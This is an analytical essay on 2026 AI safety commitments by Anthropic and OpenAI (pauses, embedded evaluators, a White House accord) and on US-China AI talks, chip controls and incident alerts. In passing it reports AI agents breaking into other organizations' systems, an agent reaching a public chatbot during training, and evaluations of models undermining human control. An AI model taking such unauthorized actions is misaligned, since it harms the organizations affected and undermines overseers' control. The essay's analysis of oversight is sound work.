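Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm.

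Anthropic's reasoning fits the assurance game, in which holding back alone is the worst outcome. But under the new rule, Anthropic would not have to pause in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

According to a commentary from Fudan University, by June 2026 Anthropic had publicly proposed that leading labs in several countries stop together, subject to effective verification, and had argued that a pause by one lab would achieve much less.

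### The employee statement and the pauses

The following month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

The signatories did not promise to slow anything themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Common knowledge matters if the race is an assurance game, but signing requires little sacrifice, so a signature is better evidence of what employees want than of what their employers will do.

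OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. OpenAI spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it was preparing to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time the company described the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

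Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. But both companies had just discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which would have been reason enough to stop.

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time halting the training and testing of its most capable models, after one of its agents reached a public chatbot during a training task. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. OpenAI later said the September pause had hurt it competitively.

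### A promise and a matching promise

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic made the pledge that drew the clearest response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products.

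Anthropic unilaterally pledged to provide the means of verification, though Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other companies. It left most of the restraint for later, because the slowdown he called for depended on companies in democratic countries agreeing on limits, and then on governments reaching an understanding with rivals such as China.

Altman quickly agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but only Altman is reported to have matched the commitment.

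Amodei calls his explanation for why rivals copy such moves a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can lead a company to respond to a pledge even if it has no wish to return a favor.

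The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice influenced them. He adds that a company that tries to lead in safety by staying at the frontier also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

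With a joint pledge, no company has to fear being the only one to accept a burden. But companies face no penalty for breaking this pledge, and Chinese developers did not sign it. Its terms are also less definite than what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. A company could satisfy an outside auditor's requirements without giving anyone employee-level access.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that when OpenAI announced its first agreements with evaluators in November, it linked them to the accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that the company did not mention Altman's promise of September 12. A weak promise that everyone makes can give a company a respectable way to retreat from a stronger one it made earlier.

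### The access OpenAI gave

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced on November 16 that it would admit four organizations:

- Apollo Research would investigate whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce would examine the quality of the company's own alignment tests.
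- Goodfire would analyze the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| What Anthropic promised and OpenAI agreed to match | What OpenAI's first agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Ongoing access | Pilots, including six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Access like an employee's | Selected models, data and records, with no access to internal Slack messages |
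| Checks on whether the company follows its own safety practices | Tests of particular risks and safeguards, but no general check |
| Reports on incidents | A search for misbehavior in one training run |
| Assessment of training as well as finished models | Access to some training data and partly trained models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI decides which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.

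Transluce can read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the group's staff, can request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results about internal models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.

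Critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over who asks the questions and who answers them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, compared the arrangement to letting an employee discuss work only with approved colleagues.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regarded the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors bargain with the company for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public commitment. OpenAI had reportedly fired the three for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. The dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees reluctant to talk to the assessors.

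OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was providing "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report.

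The critics are right that the first phase does not meet the wording of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the promise had no deadline, and OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. If that happens, the November agreements will look more like a slow start than a broken promise.

Under the terms, Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research may explain how restrictions affected its conclusions. This helps rivals and regulators judge whether the access was adequate, even when they can't see the evidence.

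OpenAI was probably responding to more than Anthropic's example. California sued OpenAI the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. Anthropic has also not clearly set a higher standard in practice. Mowshowitz thinks neither lab has provided full employee-like access, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and awkward.

More access would not guarantee a thorough inspection. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

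### A delay at Anthropic and a proposal from OpenAI

On November 30 Amodei announced the six-week delay in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during the pause, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

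A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published a proposal for shared capability limits that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before crossing the first threshold, a company would have to show that it could reliably monitor what its models were doing. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They asked other developers to make the same commitment.

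The proposal was less specific than Amodei's and did not explain who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces it to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on November 22, so it was not simply a reply to Anthropic.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability with *perplexity*, alongside other tests. A model reads a text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. A model that gave each of those pieces a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

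Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs. One reason is that labs divide text differently. Suppose two labs' models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one lab splits the passage into 100 pieces and the other splits it into 75, the first model's perplexity is 2³, or 8, and the second's is 2⁴, or 16, although both predicted the passage equally well.

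According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account based partly on TechCrunch's reporting, perplexity doesn't measure improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore shift competition toward better reasoning.

OpenAI made a concession it can't take back when it published how its models' perplexity had changed over time, because competitors now have those figures. But the figures come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside can verify them.

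### Is the delay a costly signal?

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12 and 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

Anthropic has also been speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes a METR study based on the company's internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it made in 12 weeks the year before. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks,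 it would advance 77 percent further in a year than at its earlier pace.

A delay is evidence of a company's sincerity only if it would hurt an insincere company more. Suppose a company that stops all large-scale training for six weeks loses 6 units and gains 3 in reputation. A sincere company also values the safety work it does in that time at 4, so it comes out 1 unit ahead. An insincere company doesn't value the safety work, but if it secretly uses its computers to improve another model, it loses only 2 units and, with the reputation gain, also comes out 1 ahead. Because both companies gain by announcing a delay, outsiders can't tell them apart. If inspectors could rule out the secret work, the insincere company would end up 3 units behind and would not announce a delay.

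One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a deception. A third thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for so little.

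Embedded evaluators are best placed to settle the question, if they can see training schedules and records of how Anthropic uses its computers. A late release would prove little, since outsiders don't know when the company had planned to release the model. Anthropic is now a public company, so misleading investors about the delay could bring lawsuits. That makes an outright lie less likely but would not stop the company from exaggerating how much the delay hurt it.

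### The commercial reading

Anthropic raised about $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, although many things can move a new stock in a day. If appearing cautious makes a company more valuable, an insincere company also has a reason to appear cautious.

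Critics had suggested commercial motives earlier. Alberto mentions the interpretation that Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of the share sale. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which a leading company shapes rules to keep out competitors. In October 2026, critics seized on a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the bill, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws.

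The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many distrust the industry. Some of Amodei's November proposals would also be strange choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance with federal law to shield AI companies from liability.

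A company can profit from restraint and still make everyone safer. The profit matters mainly because it makes restraint weaker evidence of what the company would do when safety and profit conflict. Rules that hurt smaller competitors would be a problem even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

### What would count as reciprocation

A rival's concession would reciprocate Anthropic's delay only if it came afterward, imposed a comparable burden, and went beyond what the rival's own safety incidents required. OpenAI's September pause came before Anthropic's delay and followed a safety incident. Its November proposal came after Anthropic's delay but included no new delay.

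Anthropic attributes its delay to its own standards, though it could have been a response to OpenAI's pause. One LessWrong commenter estimated that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. If so, the delay may have barely set Anthropic back relative to OpenAI, its closest rival, though both lost time relative to their other competitors.

OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Each company has therefore taken a loss without being able to count on the other. Conditional pledges could work better. For example, Anthropic might offer to wait another six weeks if OpenAI and Google delayed their next pretraining runs for as long and let METR confirm the delay.

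Competition authorities could object if rivals agreed to delay their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. For now, he has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January. A rival that slowed down in December would therefore get no further restraint from Anthropic in return.

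## Talks between governments on frontier AI

Limits that bind both American and Chinese AI companies need agreement between governments. The United States and China have discussed AI on and off since May 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to Washington, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No two governments had agreed to limit how capable their frontier AI systems may become.

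### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to set up formal government talks on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a "modest deliverable". Their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four attendees described the meeting to the Los Angeles Times in 2026. The Americans arrived with high hopes and raised runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control. The Chinese delegates dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to US export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

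These accounts describe requests from both sides but no offers. The Americans wanted China to take a future danger seriously, and the Chinese wanted relief from a restriction already in place.

Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions months of reported resistance. The United States had already made a similar promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so this could count as a unilateral pledge that a rival eventually matched. But the agreement is weak evidence of how either government would treat a limit on something it wants, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

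The understanding also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still analyze radar data and recommend a launch to a human commander. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would rather negotiate detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

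At the Lima meeting, Xi again attacked the chip export controls, while Biden's team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep them. The two leaders could therefore reach a small agreement on AI without settling anything about chips.

### How each side read the other

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This resembles reactive devaluation, in which people value a proposal less because a rival made it. Sullivan also thought that Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about AGI and so found the risk of losing control of AI abstract. Addressing the suspicion requires evidence of American intentions, while addressing the lack of concern requires evidence of the danger.

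Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese labs openly complain about their lack of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. The newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing gets easier terms by saying it is behind. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, which Washington later decided had disadvantaged American companies.

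The Geneva meeting is consistent with both readings. A government that saw little benefit in limits would have changed the subject to chips, but so would one hiding how much it wanted limits. Beijing has the same difficulty judging American motives, since Americans would restrict China's chips whether they sincerely feared runaway AI or only wanted to stay ahead.

Some Chinese experts have described terms they could accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States had defined alone. Her view is not official policy, but it suggests that the Chinese government may care as much about who writes the rules as about their content.

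Mythos, an American AI model, seems to have changed Chinese thinking more than American diplomats did. Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to the model, which has unusually strong hacking abilities, in spring 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated these abilities as hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later began to worry that American firms could keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing also prompted quiet discussions about reviving the talks.

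### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a US official said the aim was to "open up a conversation" about a communication channel, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI. Afterward Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together" on guardrails, but when asked what kind, he called them only "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

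China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments but did not say what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. The Wire China cites US media reports that the summit's agenda also included unexpected behavior by AI systems and autonomous weapons. The two governments' interests are closest on keeping models from non-state actors, but even that could require more of China than of the United States, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download.

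Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18. In September he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Within days, they agreed to set up a channel for such alerts.

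Each alert would be an irreversible concession. Suppose a government that reports an incident loses 3 units through embarrassment and exposed weaknesses. If it stays silent and its rival mistakes the incident for an attack, it loses 20 units. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake exceeds 15 percent. The channel should therefore work best for the danger that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes, in which one country mistakes another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. It should work less well for failures inside a lab that the rival would never notice.

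Meanwhile, Trump was telling other audiences that he wanted no new rules. At the UN General Assembly, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

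### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The published accounts of what Bessent and Xi said at and after the meeting do not mention such an exchange.

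Bessent instead announced an understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would rule out a drone that chose its own target, but the second might allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

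The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) quotes Xi as calling for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. It covered strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

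The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes "minimum guardrails" look like the name of an agreement. The phrase appears to come from an interview Trump gave to NBC. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which relies on Reuters, reports him as saying that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. So the phrase reflects Trump's description of an attitude he said the two leaders shared, not a set of rules.

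The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day were no better defined, according to KJZZ.

| Meeting in 2026 | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November, and an incident channel |
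| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Closer communication on AI safety, with AI under human control |

The September accounts match most closely, and the September agreement is also the one both governments wrote down. Even so, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows that each government used its own name for the technology. That does little harm in a promise to talk, but if the two sides understood "incident" or "major military action" differently in a treaty, each could become convinced that the other had broken it.

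### Chips and minerals as bargaining counters

Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in AI talks, and Washington could stop new sales if the talks failed. China could make a similar offer by easing its controls on rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need.

The two governments traded such bargaining chips in October 2025. At a meeting in South Korea, China paused its latest restrictions on rare earths for a year, and the United States paused the expansion of its export control list. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) also notes that several informal deals between the two countries had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about the terms. This one has lasted longer, perhaps because each side could restore its own restrictions if the other did. *Trump, Xi signal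 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that later meetings extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027.

Some difficulties over minerals remained after the truce. After the May summit, the White House said only that China would "address" American concerns about shortages of elements such as yttrium and neodymium. Financial News (2026) reports that the two governments reached no specific agreement on the shortages.

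An American concession on chips was less successful. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-tier AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Beijing then held up the purchases. Deliveries to ten approved buyers had stalled at the time of the May summit, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders".

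This is surprising, because looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. Lee explains that Chinese AI companies want the chips, but security officials worry that buying them would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Washington's ability to cancel a license protects it but makes the license less valuable to Beijing. If a Chinese company built its products around the H200, Washington could threaten to cancel the license.

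Chip sales are also harder to reverse than they look. Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 chips a month for three months before the US government cancels its license, and each chip stays useful for four years. The company keeps 30,000 chips, which can provide 1.44 million chip-months of computing. If it had rented the same growing number of chips in a foreign data center, it would have had only 60,000 chip-months before losing access, or about 4 percent as much, though it would still keep any models it had trained.

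Renting would therefore be the safer concession for Washington to offer, but the United States has moved to restrict it. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington may be able to relax the rule later in exchange for a Chinese concession, although nobody has shown that this was the rule's purpose.

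### Is there a link to the AI talks?

Trump and Xi raised chips and AI guardrails at the same summit in May, Bessent speaks for the administration on both, and the Chinese delegates in Geneva linked the two from the start. These facts show that the governments discuss chips and guardrails together, but they are not evidence that either government has offered one in exchange for the other.

Other explanations fit the individual moves at least as well. Washington asked for money, not restraint on AI, in return for H200 licenses. Mythos is a better explanation than the licenses for the revival of the talks in May, because Beijing was not accepting the chips anyway. When the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November, Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were facing criticism at home over their ties to Nvidia's chief executive.

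The new rule also did not stop Xi from calling for cooperation on AI safety three days later. This suggests Beijing was willing to keep the two subjects apart, at least for that meeting. But it had little to gain by leaving talks that had imposed few obligations on it.

The main argument for linking limits on frontier AI with chip controls is that each government could accept a measure it would otherwise refuse in exchange for one it wants. Suppose a limit on frontier AI would leave the United States 15 units better off and China 5 units worse off, because it would fix China in second place. Looser chip controls would leave China 12 units better off and the United States 4 units worse off. China would refuse the limit by itself, and the United States would refuse to loosen the controls by itself. Together, the two measures would leave the United States 11 units better off and China 7 units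 better off.

Beijing seems to value relief from export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concludes that in May Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls while buying time. The United States would also have less reason to fear chip sales if both countries had accepted a verified cap on training compute.

One argument against linking a chip deal to an AI limit is that the extra chips could help Chinese developers evade the limit. If that reduced the limit's value to the United States from 15 units to 3, the whole exchange would leave the United States 1 unit worse off. Linked deals can also be fragile. If a deal on chips and a deal on AI each have an independent 80 percent chance of lasting a year, the chance that both last is 64 percent. If the failure of either deal ends the other, each is less likely to last than it would be alone.

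Threats are riskier than offers. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in DigiChina that using supply chains as weapons has become a dead end, because every control invites retaliation and harms more private companies. Tying safety talks to new controls could also strengthen Chinese suspicions that safety is a pretext for holding the country back.

When Washington should trade its leverage over chip sales depends on how quickly China can make its own advanced chips. In November Trump said that "China makes chips too" and would make more if the United States stopped selling chips there. If he is right, American leverage is shrinking and Washington should trade it soon. Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, in which case Washington can wait. Neither man is a neutral judge, because each view suits a particular policy.

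Modest measures such as incident alerts probably don't need to be tied to a deal on chips, because both governments benefit from them directly. But Beijing would want something in return for a strict compute cap that kept China behind.

### Summits, the United Nations and American opposition

Wider negotiations have not produced limits on frontier AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". Britain said that the text did not deal adequately with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. Adding more about national security dangers might have won over Britain but made the United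 States even less willing to sign.

Kraus argues that the retreat from AI safety had causes besides Trump. In 2023, for instance, France wanted to protect its own AI companies and joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict European rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 the G7 group of rich democracies issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary and set no limits on AI development. The head of the American delegation said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

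In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was planned for Geneva in July 2026. These bodies can collect evidence and let countries without frontier developers take part, but they can't impose limits. Chatham House warns that the UN's practice of seeking consensus may reduce agreements to whatever the least willing member accepts.

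In July 2026, China launched a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. The organization may improve Beijing's outside option, since China would have partners for its own standards if talks with Washington failed. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

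Trump's public attacks on global rules rule out a UN treaty more firmly than a deal with China. The attacks look like Schelling's tactic of taking a public position so that retreat would be embarrassing. But about eight weeks after he rejected a "globalist scheme" at the UN, Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi. He can reconcile the two by treating a bargain between two leaders as something other than global regulation.

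Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Its argument about the United States leaves out the benefit of restraining Chinese developers as well. China's objection to inspections is a serious obstacle to limits on capability, but inspectors might be able to check a compute cap without seeing the models. Chatham House expects durable rules to emerge mainly after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is plain.

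### Which mechanisms the talks can test

| Mechanism | Evidence from the talks | Can it be tested yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched concessions that either side can withdraw | The pauses in mineral and export controls | Yes, but only for trade |
| Distrust of a concession that the giver can cancel | Beijing's reluctance to accept H200 chips | Partly |
| Mistakes about reservation points | Conflicting accounts of Geneva | No, because the true limits are hidden |
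| Deadlock over a capability limit | Neither government has publicly proposed terms | No |
| Irreversible concessions on frontier AI | None between the governments | No |
| Verification | No limit whose observance anyone could check | No |

The record is most useful as evidence that the two countries can match concessions when each side acts at about the same time, knows what the other has done and can withdraw its own concession. But the matched pauses also ended measures that were hurting businesses in both countries, so they are weak evidence that either would slow development of its most promising technology.

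Neither government has publicly said what terms it would accept, so the absence of a capability limit does not by itself show that the talks are deadlocked. The governments may have missed a possible agreement, or no agreement may be possible. A concrete proposal, even one the other side refused, would be better evidence of which is true than another promise of guardrails.

The incident channel could test reciprocity on AI sooner. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might have warranted an alert, but it happened before the channel existed. If one government reports a similar failure before journalists discover it and the other later reports one of its own, that will be better evidence of reciprocity than anything the talks have produced so far. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that officials could not agree on what counts as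 an incident, or that they had decided to hide one.
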